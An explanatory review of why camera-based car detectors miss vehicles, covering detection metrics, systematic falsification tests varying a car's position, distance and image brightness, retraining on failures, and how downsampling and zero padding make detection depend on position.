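# Missed cars in camera-based object detection for autonomous vehicles: the effects of lateral position, distance and brightness

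## What does a camera-based car detector do, and when has it missed a car?

Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles use object detectors to locate other vehicles in camera images. An object detector is a neural network that takes one image and returns a set of boxes marking where objects are, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Sometimes it returns no usable box for a car that a person would immediately spot in the same image. This is called a missed detection, a miss or, in much of the literature, a "false negative".

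Collision warning systems depended on boxes before today's networks. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues computed the time to contact with a vehicle ahead, and whether a collision was likely, directly from the vehicle's size and position in the image. Both measurements come from the box, so the method can't make these calculations for a vehicle without one.

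Early experiments on missed cars used both image classifiers and detectors. A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture ("is there a car in this picture?"), while a detector has to locate each car ("where are the cars?"). *Object Recognition*, a chapter of an online MIT textbook on computer vision, treats classification and localization as separate tasks. The error rates of classifiers and detectors are not interchangeable. In a picture of three cars, a classifier that answers "car" is correct, but a detector that boxes only one of them has missed two.

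A camera records light from the scene in fine detail but does not measure distance. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser light, and both measure distance from what comes back. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports that radar has more noise and more false alarms than a camera.

### From the sensor to the brakes

The camera's sensor collects light for a fraction of a second and stores it as raw values. A car can be lost at this stage if noise hides it or glare drives the values to their maximum. An image processor then turns the raw values into a normal picture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) lists tone mapping, colour correction, denoising and sharpening among the steps, which can reduce the contrast between a grey car and a grey road. *SoK* (2024), a study of vehicle camera security, notes that the detector normally receives only the processed picture.

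*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced misses to the network component that caused them. The network first computes feature maps, grids of numbers that summarise the visual patterns in each part of the image. It then needs candidate regions. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, proposes about 1,000 of them; RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, skips the proposals and examines all 163,206 boxes of a fixed grid. If no candidate covers the car, the detector misses it.

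Each surviving candidate goes through a regressor, which adjusts the edges of the box, and a classifier, which scores it for every class and for "background". The regressor can move a good box off the car, and the classifier can score the car as another class or as background. The detector then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold.

The remaining boxes usually include several per car, so a last step removes duplicates. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes the common method, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the rest. This can delete the boxes for a second car half hidden behind the first, so the detector misses that car. It can also delete a well-placed box if a badly placed box on the same car has a higher score.

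Miller and colleagues counted these failures on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, where Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Classifier failures, including badly ranked scores, caused 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's, while the regressor caused 2.5% at most. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for detecting drones with a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Of 15,215 misses, 67.6% had a well-placed box with too low a score, 21.7% had only badly placed boxes, 8.7% were lost in duplicate removal, and 2.0% had no overlapping candidate. In both counts, the network had usually placed a box on the object but scored it too low. However, neither count is about cars on a road, and Miller and colleagues found that the shares change a good deal from one dataset to another,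 so the percentages should not be carried over.

A tracker links the detector's boxes from frame to frame and can bridge a short gap, but it cannot start without a detection. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector first finds the car 10 frames late, which is one second at the dataset's 10 frames per second, the collision may already have happened. A tracker can also drop a car after repeated misses. The one in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does so after nine in a row, and in the scenario studied there, with a stopped car ahead, five further misses lead to a crash. In *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), a camera system on a bicycle confirmed 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles. Of the seven it missed, four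 were hidden by other vehicles and three were detected too sporadically to form a track.

The planner takes the list of objects and chooses an action. The braking controller in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a demand for each object from factors such as its range and time to collision. The largest demand determines whether the vehicle keeps its speed, slows or brakes hard. A missed car adds no demand. In the paper's example, a detected car ahead requires slowing and an undetected car cutting in requires hard braking, but the vehicle only slows because the second car is not on the list. The planner also gets no warning that a car is missing, which is why *TRIM* (2026), a paper on lidar detectors, describes such a failure as silent.

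End-to-end systems, in which one network turns images into a planned path, are a partial exception because planning can use internal features as well as finished detections. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that these features still contain some information about objects the system had not detected, although collisions with such objects were harder to predict.

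### Hits, misses and average precision

To count misses, researchers compare the detector's boxes with reference boxes drawn by people or supplied by a simulator. They measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A car usually counts as missed unless a detector box has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the car's reference box.

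For example, a car's true box might be 60 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 3,000 square pixels, and the confidence threshold might be 0.5. If a predicted box of the same size is 6 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 54 × 50 = 2,700 square pixels and together cover 3,300, so the IoU is 2,700 / 3,300 = 0.82. If the shift is 24 pixels, they share 1,800 and cover 4,200, and the IoU drops to 0.43.

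| Predicted box | IoU | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels off | 0.82 | 0.90 | Hit |
| 24 pixels off | 0.43 | 0.90 | Miss, and also a false alarm |
| 6 pixels off | 0.82 | 0.30 | Miss |

The misplaced box counts against the detector twice, though a vehicle might well brake for it. The same 24-pixel error would pass on a car half as far away, where the box would be twice as wide. The low-scoring box is discarded and leaves no record. Rules for a hit vary, so the same output can be a hit in one publication and a miss in another. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* accepts any detection with a score of at least 0.2 whose centre lies within 2 metres of the object's.

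Two ratios summarise many such cases, as *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) sets out:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold is lowered step by step. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes.

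Suppose a test set contains two cars and the detector returns three boxes: a correct one scored 0.9, a false alarm scored 0.6 and a correct one scored 0.4. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 at full recall, which gives an AP of about 0.83. A vehicle that runs this detector at a threshold of 0.5 discards the box scored 0.4 and misses one of the two cars. AP is a fair way to compare detectors, but it does not measure the share of cars missed at a given threshold. Averaging over classes can hide individual misses further, so *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor to flag detector failures, labels an image as an error if even one object goes unmatched.

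"Average precision" can have a different meaning in older work. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use it for the mean of each image's precision, without computing a precision-recall curve or varying the threshold. They also count a whole image as misclassified when its precision or recall is below 0.75. Their images contain one to three cars, so missing a single car always makes the image count as misclassified.

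The reference boxes are also incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked samples from four well-known datasets and found objects that the original annotators had left out. If a detector overlooks one of these objects, the error isn't counted as a miss, and a correct detection is counted as a false alarm.

### Why not simply lower the threshold?

Lowering the threshold recovers missed objects whose boxes scored too low, but it also lets in boxes around shadows, signs and bushes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a study still in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off for YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector. They set the threshold separately for each driving condition so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. This produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image on photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow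 and sand, and 43 to 117 per image on night images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. YOLOv8x was trained on COCO's everyday photographs. A detector trained on road scenes would presumably do better, but lowering its threshold would still add false alarms.

The vehicle also reacts to false alarms. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that false alarms often make a test vehicle stop or swerve for phantom objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows one false object through 24 frames of recorded driving. The braking required is moderate, at 1.46 m/s², but lasts so long that the object scores worst for disruption of those examined. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row filters out many phantoms but reacts later to real cars.

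Taylor and colleagues put the choice into one number, λ, the false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that a box holds a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping is the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

so someone who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss keeps every box with at least a one-in-ten chance of being real. A detector's raw score is not such a probability. Ramanagopal and colleagues ran two of their car detectors at a threshold of 0.5 but had to set Faster R-CNN to 0.98, because it gave high scores to so many false alarms.

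### Position, distance and brightness

Dreossi and colleagues built their test pictures by pasting cars onto photographs of roads, and among the settings they varied were the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. Simple geometry ties the first two together. For an idealised pinhole camera,

image height = focal length in pixels × real height / depth

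sideways offset in pixels = focal length in pixels × lateral offset / depth

where depth is the distance along the viewing direction and the offset counts from the centre of the image. *Camera Modeling and Calibration*, another chapter of the MIT textbook, derives both from similar triangles. The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length multiplied by the number of pixels per unit of sensor width.

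With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide at a depth of 30 m gives a box 50 pixels high and 60 wide, as in the example above. If the car is 3 m to the right, its centre is 100 pixels right of the image centre. At 60 m, and still 3 m to the right, its box is 25 pixels high and 30 wide, and its centre is only 50 pixels from the image centre. So a car that moves straight away from the camera looks smaller and appears closer to the middle of the image. A car 100 pixels off centre may be 3 m to the side at a depth of 30 m or 6 m to the side at 60 m. A finding about "lateral position" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the position was measured in metres or pixels.

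The first formula can also be rearranged to estimate depth from a single image: depth equals focal length times real size divided by image size. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of two depth cues; the other is the height in the image at which the object touches the ground. A box 45 pixels high instead of 50 easily passes the IoU test, but it puts the car at 33 m instead of 30. Such errors can affect braking. In one frame shown by Pham Cong and colleagues, a low-resolution detector's estimate for a truck made the planner slow down. At higher resolution, the truck was found to be closing less quickly, and the planner kept its speed.

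Brightness can refer to scene light, exposure or image brightness. Scene light comes from sources such as the sun, street lamps and headlights. Exposure is how much of that light the sensor collects for one image, which depends mainly on shutter time and aperture. Image brightness is the level of the pixel values in the resulting picture. A camera can use a longer exposure at dusk to produce a picture as bright as one taken at noon, and software can brighten a picture without any extra light. The "exposure" step in *AdaptiveISP* multiplies the image by 2^p, with p between −3.5 and 3.5, so it can brighten or darken the image by a factor of up to about 11. Dreossi and colleagues also adjusted brightness in software. Such tests measure how a detector responds to pixel values. They do not reproduce the effect of a low sun shining into the lens, which makes the sensor lose detail that darkening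 the picture later cannot restore.

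## Where do detectors fail when a car's position, distance and image brightness are varied?

In 2017 and 2018, Tommaso Dreossi, Sanjit Seshia and several co-authors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published four papers on finding such failures systematically. They moved a car around a road picture, changed the look of the picture and recorded where a neural network stopped recognising the car. The work grew out of a question about braking. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) investigated whether a simulated vehicle could hit a car ahead because the network processing its camera images had failed to recognise it. They could not test every possible picture, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values with 256 levels each. That allows 256 to the power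 of 1,800,000 images, nearly all of them meaningless noise. The group therefore used only pictures that differ in ways a driver would notice.

### A cube of pictures

The method starts with a photograph of an empty road, in this case a two-lane highway through a desert, and a cut-out picture of a car. Software pastes the car onto the road at a size that suits its distance, then makes the picture brighter or darker. Three numbers describe the result:

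- lateral position, from the left of the road (0) to the right (1)
- depth, from close to the camera (0) to far away (1)
- image brightness, from dark (0) to bright (1)

Every picture is then a point in a cube. The corner (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with a nearby car on the left, and (1, 1, 1) is a bright picture with a distant car on the right. Because the software places the car, the car's correct location is already known and nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

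The depth axis appears to cover 200 m. In their examples, Dreossi and colleagues give cars 40 m, 45 m and 56 m away depth values of 0.2, 0.225 and 0.28, so one unit of depth equals 200 m.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, handled perspective with the vanishing point, where the edges of the road meet in the picture. As the depth value rises, the car shrinks and moves towards that point. The lateral axis is limited to the width of the road, so a value of 1 puts the car at the right-hand edge at any depth. For *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi and colleagues built a tool in which the user draws a trapezoid on each road to mark where cars may stand and sets the car's scale at the near and far ends.

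A pasted car keeps the lighting of its original photograph, so its shading may not match the road. Changing its distance alters only its size and place in the image, whereas haze and lens blur also affect a real car 150 m away. Moving the car sideways also changes what is behind it. If a network misses the car on the left and finds it on the right, the cause may be a hedge on the left rather than the car's position.

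### Choosing which pictures to make

A thousand pictures allow only about ten values on each of three axes, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. On a 200 m depth axis, neighbouring pictures are then roughly 20 m apart. Random points also bunch together and leave gaps, so the group used sequences that fill the cube more evenly. Mathematicians measure unevenness by the discrepancy:

discrepancy = the largest value of | share of the points in a box − volume of the box |

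where the box can be any rectangular box inside the cube, with its sides parallel to the cube's. If some box takes up 10% of the cube but contains only 4% of the points, the discrepancy is at least 0.06. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps this number small.

One such sequence, the Halton sequence, is built by writing each picture's number in a chosen base, reversing the digits and putting them after the point. In base 2, picture 1 gives 0.1, or one half. Picture 2, written 10, gives 0.01, or a quarter, and picture 3, written 11, gives 0.11, or three quarters. These can serve as lateral positions. For the same pictures, base 3 gives depths of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9, and base 5 gives brightness values of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5. The first picture therefore shows a car in the middle of the road, a third of the way out, in a fairly dark image.

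A lattice sequence gives picture number i out of m the coordinates

(i/m, fractional part of i × α, fractional part of i × β)

where α and β are irrational numbers. With √2 and √3, the first of 1,000 pictures is at (0.001, 0.414, 0.732) and the second at (0.002, 0.828, 0.464). The tester has to choose m in advance, whereas a Halton sequence can stop at any point.

Sampling evenly is good at finding clusters of errors but can miss isolated ones. Dreossi and colleagues compared a Halton sequence with a regular grid only on a network that recognises cows. Both runs found the same cluster of misclassified pictures, but only one found an isolated error elsewhere.

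In *Systematic Testing*, the group also searched directly for low scores, which saves time when each picture is costly to test. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from the values known so far. For any untested point it gives a predicted detector score and an uncertainty (a standard deviation). The next picture is the one with the lowest value of

predicted score − √β × uncertainty

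where the constant β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose √β is 2. A point with a predicted score of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.05 comes to 0.30. A point with a predicted score of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.20 comes to 0.20, so the search tries this second point, about which it has less information. As results come in, the pictures pile up around the detector's weak spots. That is useful for finding failures, but the share of misses among such pictures is far higher than in the cube as a whole.

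### What the maps showed

*Compositional Falsification* covers two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both are classifiers, so a miss here means that the network did not recognise a car anywhere in the picture. Dreossi and colleagues ran each network on 1,000 pictures of the desert road, chosen with a lattice sequence. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but had more trouble with cars in the middle of the road. The group suggests that its training pictures may have included too few cars there. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures. The group singled out one of its misses because it was surrounded by correct answers. That miss, at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), was a car on the left, about 5 m from the camera, in a picture of medium brightness.

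The group interpolated between the separate points to get a simple function that predicts, for any point in the cube, whether the network would recognise the car. They then checked the function against the network on 300 random pictures. If the two disagree too often, the algorithm adds more points and repeats. They disagreed on 26 pictures for AlexNet (a share of 0.0867) and 52 for Inception-v3 (0.1733). These shares measure the function's errors, not the rate at which each network missed cars. Inception-v3 was the better network on these pictures, although interpolation predicted its answers less well.

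Two pairs of pictures isolate the effect of lateral position better than the map does. At a brightness of 0.2, AlexNet missed a car in the middle of the road at 45 m but recognised it at the right-hand edge at the same distance and brightness. At 56 m it missed the car in the middle and recognised it at the left-hand edge. The group inferred these results from a braking simulation, in which the vehicle hit the car in one picture of each pair and avoided it in the other. Two pairs are very little evidence, and they don't show whether the position or the changed background made the difference.

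*Systematic Testing* used a Halton sequence to make 1,000 pictures of one car, a Honda Civic, pasted onto one countryside road. It ran two detectors on them: SqueezeDet, designed for driving, and YOLO, a general-purpose detector. For each picture, it plotted the confidence score and the IoU against the position of the car's centre, rather than sorting the results into hits and misses. SqueezeDet generally did well on both measures but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's scores and IoU fell as the car moved away, and it had a blind area on the far left.

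IoU falls partly because the same error in pixels reduces the overlap proportionally more when the box is smaller. This doesn't explain the fall in confidence.

The two detectors failed in different places on the same scene. If the failures on the right had occurred only because the Civic blended into the background, YOLO should have had trouble there too. At least part of the pattern therefore comes from the detector's design or training, so one detector's blind spots are a poor guide to another's.

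Dreossi and colleagues limit these findings to this one combination of car and road, and they note that a full comparison would need many combinations. All four networks date from 2016 or earlier. Detectors of 2025 and 2026 differ from them in design and training, so they can't be expected to have the same blind spots. The method can still be used on newer detectors because it needs only pictures and the network's output.

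### Do far, bright scenes produce misses?

None of the four papers describes misses clustering in the far, bright corner of the cube, although the car is small there and the picture may look washed out.

| Network | Evidence on distance | Evidence on brightness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Misses in mid-road at 40 to 56 m | The same misses are all at brightness 0.2 |
| Inception-v3 | One isolated miss at about 5 m and one far away | The isolated miss is at brightness 0.46 |
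| SqueezeDet (one car, one road) | No trend reported | None reported |
| YOLO | Score and IoU fell with distance | None reported |

*Compositional Falsification* maps the failures of AlexNet and Inception-v3 by lateral position, depth and brightness, so it is the most likely place to find a pattern involving brightness. However, its two-dimensional map of lateral position and depth covers only a brightness of 0.2, which is near the dark end. This map can show where AlexNet is likely to miss a car in a dark picture, but we would need similar maps of brighter pictures to tell whether detection is better or worse in them. The paper also plots all 1,000 points in three dimensions, but it draws no conclusion about brightness from either plot.

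In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) returned to Inception-v3 and the same three axes, and picked out two misclassified pictures. One shows a car too far away to be a hazard, and the other shows a car close enough to be one and slightly on the wrong side of the road. The first picture shows that Inception-v3 can miss a distant car, but not that distance made a miss more likely. They do not describe either picture as bright.

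Two other details could mislead a reader looking for the far, bright corner. The worked example in *Systematic Testing* has a similar cube, but its third axis is contrast, and 1 stands for low contrast. The corner (1, 1, 1) is therefore a distant car in a low-contrast image, which need not be bright. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* uses three sample rows to show the format of its record of failures. The rows look like far, bright failures because their depth values are all between 0.7 and 0.9 and their brightness values are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, but they are only illustrations, and one of them describes a tunnel.

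That leaves some support for "far", from tests of YOLO on one road with one car, and none for "bright". Bright light may still be a problem in ways that brightening a finished picture does not reproduce. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists excessive brightness, sun flare and darkness among the conditions that strain a camera's dynamic range.

### Error tables and the missing denominator

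*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* reports the largest of these experiments. Dreossi and colleagues extended the picture generator to 35 roads and 36 car models, with one to three cars in each picture. Fourteen numbers describe each picture: the road, the car models, the lateral position and depth of each car, and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated pictures, and it had an average recall of 98.4% on 750 others.

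The researchers then generated more pictures and kept the ones on which the detector failed. To find out what the failures had in common, they listed each one as a row in an "error table", with a column for every feature, including some that people had added by hand, such as the colour of the car.

For features without a natural order, such as the car model, they counted which combinations came up most often. In a table of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The group concluded that the detector does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 of 500 is only the share of failures with this scene, 2.6%. The detector's failure rate on the scene depends on how many such pictures the generator made in total. The detector failed on all of them if there were 13, but on fewer than 1% if there were 2,000.

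The group analyzed ordered features with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and weights each feature by its contribution to that direction. In the table of 500 failures, the lateral position of the first car had a weight of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44. In a second analysis, the weights were 0.77 for lateral position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness.

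The squares of all the weights add up to 1. In the second analysis, the squares of the four published weights add up to 0.97, which leaves about 0.03 for all the other ordered features, including depth. The weight for depth was therefore at most about 0.16.

The meaning of a large weight is less clear, because the group interprets it in two opposite ways. In the method description, they call a feature with a large weight a "don't care", meaning that the detector fails whatever value the feature has. But in the first result, they conclude from the large weights that the detector is not robust to changes in lateral position, brightness and contrast. For the second analysis, they write that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars are. This fits the "don't care" reading for lateral position, which has the largest weight. Under that reading, however, the detector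 should be most sensitive to the features with the smallest weights, and these include depth, which is also part of a car's location.

Mathematically, a large weight is closer to a sign that a feature doesn't matter. Suppose a detector fails on every dark picture and on no others, wherever the car is. The failures are then spread across the whole road but have similar brightness, so lateral position gets a large weight and brightness a small one, although the failures depend only on brightness. But a large weight does not always mean that a feature is unimportant. A detector that fails only at the two edges of the road would also produce failures that are widely spread in lateral position, and there the position matters a great deal. The spread also depends on how widely the generator varied each feature. And it is impossible to tell from a weight of 0.44 for brightness whether the failures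 were in bright pictures or dark ones.

An analysis of failures alone can't settle the matter, because it leaves out the pictures on which the detector succeeded. An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose a search generates 1,000 pictures with one car in each, and most of them happen to be bright:

| Brightness | Pictures | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 100 | 20 | 20% |
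| Medium | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Bright | 600 | 30 | 5% |

The detector misses a car four times as often in dark pictures as in bright ones, when the misses in each row are divided by the number of pictures in that row. More of the 74 misses are in bright pictures because there are more bright pictures overall, so a list of the misses alone could be misread as evidence that bright scenes cause them.

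If the sampling is even, rows of equal width contain about the same number of pictures, and the raw counts are a fair guide. They are no longer a fair guide when the sampler draws more pictures from regions where it has already found failures. The error tables were partly meant for this kind of sampling. The generator found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts when guided by an error table, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for a Halton sequence.

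The difference between the last two figures is puzzling, because both methods cover the whole space and should find failures at roughly the same rate. One reason may be that 10,000 pictures are too few to cover 14 axes evenly, as they allow fewer than two values per axis.

The tables also mix misses with false alarms, since either error could make a picture count as a failure. On the failures found by random sampling, the original detector's average precision was 0.62 and its average recall 0.74, which suggests that false alarms were more common. The three roads that came up most often were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. Dreossi and colleagues attribute this to dense detail that leads to false alarms. The weight for lateral position may therefore partly reflect where false alarms appeared.

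### Retraining on the failures

The group mainly used the failures as training material. For each of four sampling methods, they collected 1,500 failures, added half to the original 1,500 training pictures and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained another detector with ordinary augmentation, randomly cropping, mirroring and blurring half of the original pictures. They tested every detector on one set of failures from each sampling method and a fifth set that mixed all four.

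Ordinary augmentation raised average recall on these sets by 4.5 percentage points. Adding failures found by random sampling raised it by 14.6 points, or by 14.3 points when the pictures also had to differ from one another by a minimum amount. The group reports a gain of 14.6 points for the Halton sequence, but the recall values in their results table average out to a gain of 13.3. The fourth method, cross-entropy sampling, repeatedly adjusts its sampling towards the target pictures. It had the largest gain in precision, at 16.1 points, but raised recall by only 6.2 points, making it the weakest of the four at reducing missed cars.

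Some of each gain comes from the choice of test pictures, because the group used only pictures on which the original detector had failed. Another detector, even one trained on the same data from a different random start, would probably succeed on a few of them by chance. This effect may explain part of the 4.5-point gain from ordinary augmentation. But the detectors retrained on failures were tested on the same pictures, and three of the four methods gained about 9 or 10 points more than ordinary augmentation did.

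A test set of failures can be misleading in another way. In a small experiment in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues changed the cow classifier's training so that only confident mistakes counted against it. At one setting, accuracy on earlier failures rose from 0.11 to 0.89, but accuracy on the original test pictures fell from 0.69 to 0.50, about what guessing between two answers would achieve. Retrained models should therefore be tested on ordinary pictures as well.

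SqueezeDet passed this check. The group searched for failures and retrained three times, each time continuing with the detector that had done best, and recall on ordinary pictures rose slightly. The table gives average recall in percent, and the last row shows the detector that did best on the third set of failures.

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | First set of failures | Second set | Third set |
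|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4 | 79.8 | | |
| Retrained once | 99.1 | 92.2 | 84.1 | |
| Retrained twice | 99.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| Retrained three times | 99.7 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 94.7 |

Each new set consists of failures of the detector in the row where the set first appears. After one round of retraining, the detector found 92% of the cars in the first set but only 84% of those in a second set. After two rounds, it found 70% of the cars in a third set, even though it found more than 99% of the cars in ordinary pictures. The third round fixed most of the new failures but slightly lowered recall on the older ones.

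New failures became harder to find with each search. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and Dreossi and colleagues gave up on a fourth after more than 50. They take the growing effort as an informal sign that the detector had become more reliable. This evidence covers only pictures from their own generator, which has 35 roads and 36 cars. They used synthetic pictures so that training and test data would come from the same source, and left real photographs of roads to future work.

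## Why does a car's lateral position affect whether it is detected?

Real car detectors are not fully shift equivariant, which means that moving a car sideways in the image can change the detector's score as well as move its box. Most of the detectors discussed so far are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to a tail lamp on the left should respond just as strongly to the same lamp on the right, so the score should stay the same wherever the car is, and the blind spots that Dreossi and colleagues found in mid-road and on the far left should not exist. Detectors fall short of this ideal for several reasons, some of which matter when a car moves by a single pixel and others mainly near the edge of the frame.

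### Which pixel the car falls on

To save computation, networks shrink their feature maps, for example by keeping only every second value in each direction. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a filter that responds only when part of an object lies exactly at its centre. The response is kept if that part falls on an even pixel, but lost if the object moves one pixel over. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the classifiers they tested, the final feature map is 60 times coarser than the image in each direction, so only one shift in 60 × 60 = 3,600 is certain to leave the output unchanged.

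The two researchers shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel and compared each network's predictions before and after. With ordinary crops of the photographs, the predictions of three networks changed in 6% to 7% of cases. With shrunken photographs on a black background, the figure was close to 30% for some networks. To test whether thinning was responsible, they trained two similar networks on very small pictures, one with thinning and one without. Shifts had no effect on the network without thinning, which was about as accurate as the other, but such a network would need far too much computation for full-size images.

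Object detectors are also sensitive to shifts of a single pixel. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, made four versions of every image in the COCO validation set, at most one pixel apart, and searched for the combinations that gave the best and worst average precision (AP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The best and worst scores, out of 100, were 59.0 and 53.9 for RetinaNet, 62.1 and 55.7 for Faster R-CNN, and 57.3 and 49.2 for CenterNet. These gaps overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the versions by their effect on the score. When they allowed shifts of up to 15 pixels on 100 images, RetinaNet's gap grew to 21.5 points, but the search then had 256 versions of each image to choose from instead of four.

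For a camera with a focal length of 721 pixels, one pixel spans 1.4 cm at a depth of 10 m and 7 cm at 50 m. RetinaNet's finest output grid has one cell for every 8 pixels, so a car's position relative to that grid repeats every 8 pixels, or 33 cm at 30 m. A car that drifts slightly within its lane can therefore be detected in one frame and missed in the next. Because the pattern repeats over such short distances, the grid cannot explain a blind spot several metres wide.

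The usual remedy is anti-aliasing, which blurs a feature map before downsampling it. In Manfredi and Wang's test, it reduced the gap between Faster R-CNN's best and worst scores from 6.4 to 4.6 points and hardly changed its ordinary AP. They report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, from 5.1 to 3.4 points, but the best and worst scores printed beside that figure differ by 7.2 points, so the RetinaNet result is unreliable.

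Blurring only partly fixes the problem because the network's later steps are not linear. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright point in a row of seven pixels. After blurring and thinning, the row reads (0, 4, 4, 0), or (1, 6, 1, 0) if the point was one pixel to the left. Both rows add up to 8, so the shift would not affect a simple sum. But if the next step passes on only values above 5, it drops everything in the first row and keeps the 6 in the second. In their tests, anti-aliased classifiers still changed their answer in about 15% of cases when the photographs were shrunk.

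Training on shifted images has limited benefit. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in images that resemble their training images. Of the three detectors, only CenterNet was trained with random cropping and other extensive augmentation, yet it was the most sensitive to shifts. Another option is to run the detector on all four shifted versions of an image and merge the boxes. In Manfredi and Wang's test, this raised CenterNet's AP from 53.0 to 55.2 but took four times the computation, a heavy load for a vehicle's computer.

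Newer networks often use transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another instead of relying only on local filters. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested several transformers on ImageNet photographs and found that they are also sensitive to shifts in the image. The standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the shift moved part of the picture out of view, as a turning camera would. A version designed to avoid aliasing did consistently better. The models were classifiers, so the results don't show how many cars a transformer detector would miss.

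### What the image border gives away

A filter at the edge of an image has no neighbouring pixels on one side. Most networks fill the gap with zeros in layer after layer, a step called zero padding. The zeros differ from the picture, so they mark where the border is.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can learn where an object is in an image. They placed the same small picture in the top left or the bottom right of a black image and trained a network to say which. A network with no access to position would have to guess, but one with a single layer and a single 5 by 5 pixel filter answered perfectly. They then added increasingly wide black borders, and a larger network, ResNet-18, could still tell the two places apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020)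 found that position was much harder to recover from a network without zero padding.

A network that can work out an object's position may benefit from using it, since cars are more likely to be on the road than in the sky. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that position information helps in some tasks and hurts in others. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that networks that label every pixel of an image depend heavily on the channels that carry position. Switching off these channels reduced performance much more than switching off random ones.

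The clearest case of padding causing misses involves traffic lights. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a detector that found a small traffic light in one frame and missed it in the next, although it was plainly visible in both. They fed the detector a blank image, so that any pattern in its feature maps must come from the network. Lines appeared along the borders and spread inwards with each layer. Near the top of the image, these lines formed a band in which the detector was biased towards predicting "background". A clearly visible traffic light in this band scored only 7%, and shifting the whole image up or down raised the score again.

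Alsallakh and colleagues then filled the border with mirrored pixels instead of zeros and retrained the detector. AP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 49.6% to 57%, and the detector could find traffic lights in the band where it had previously missed them.

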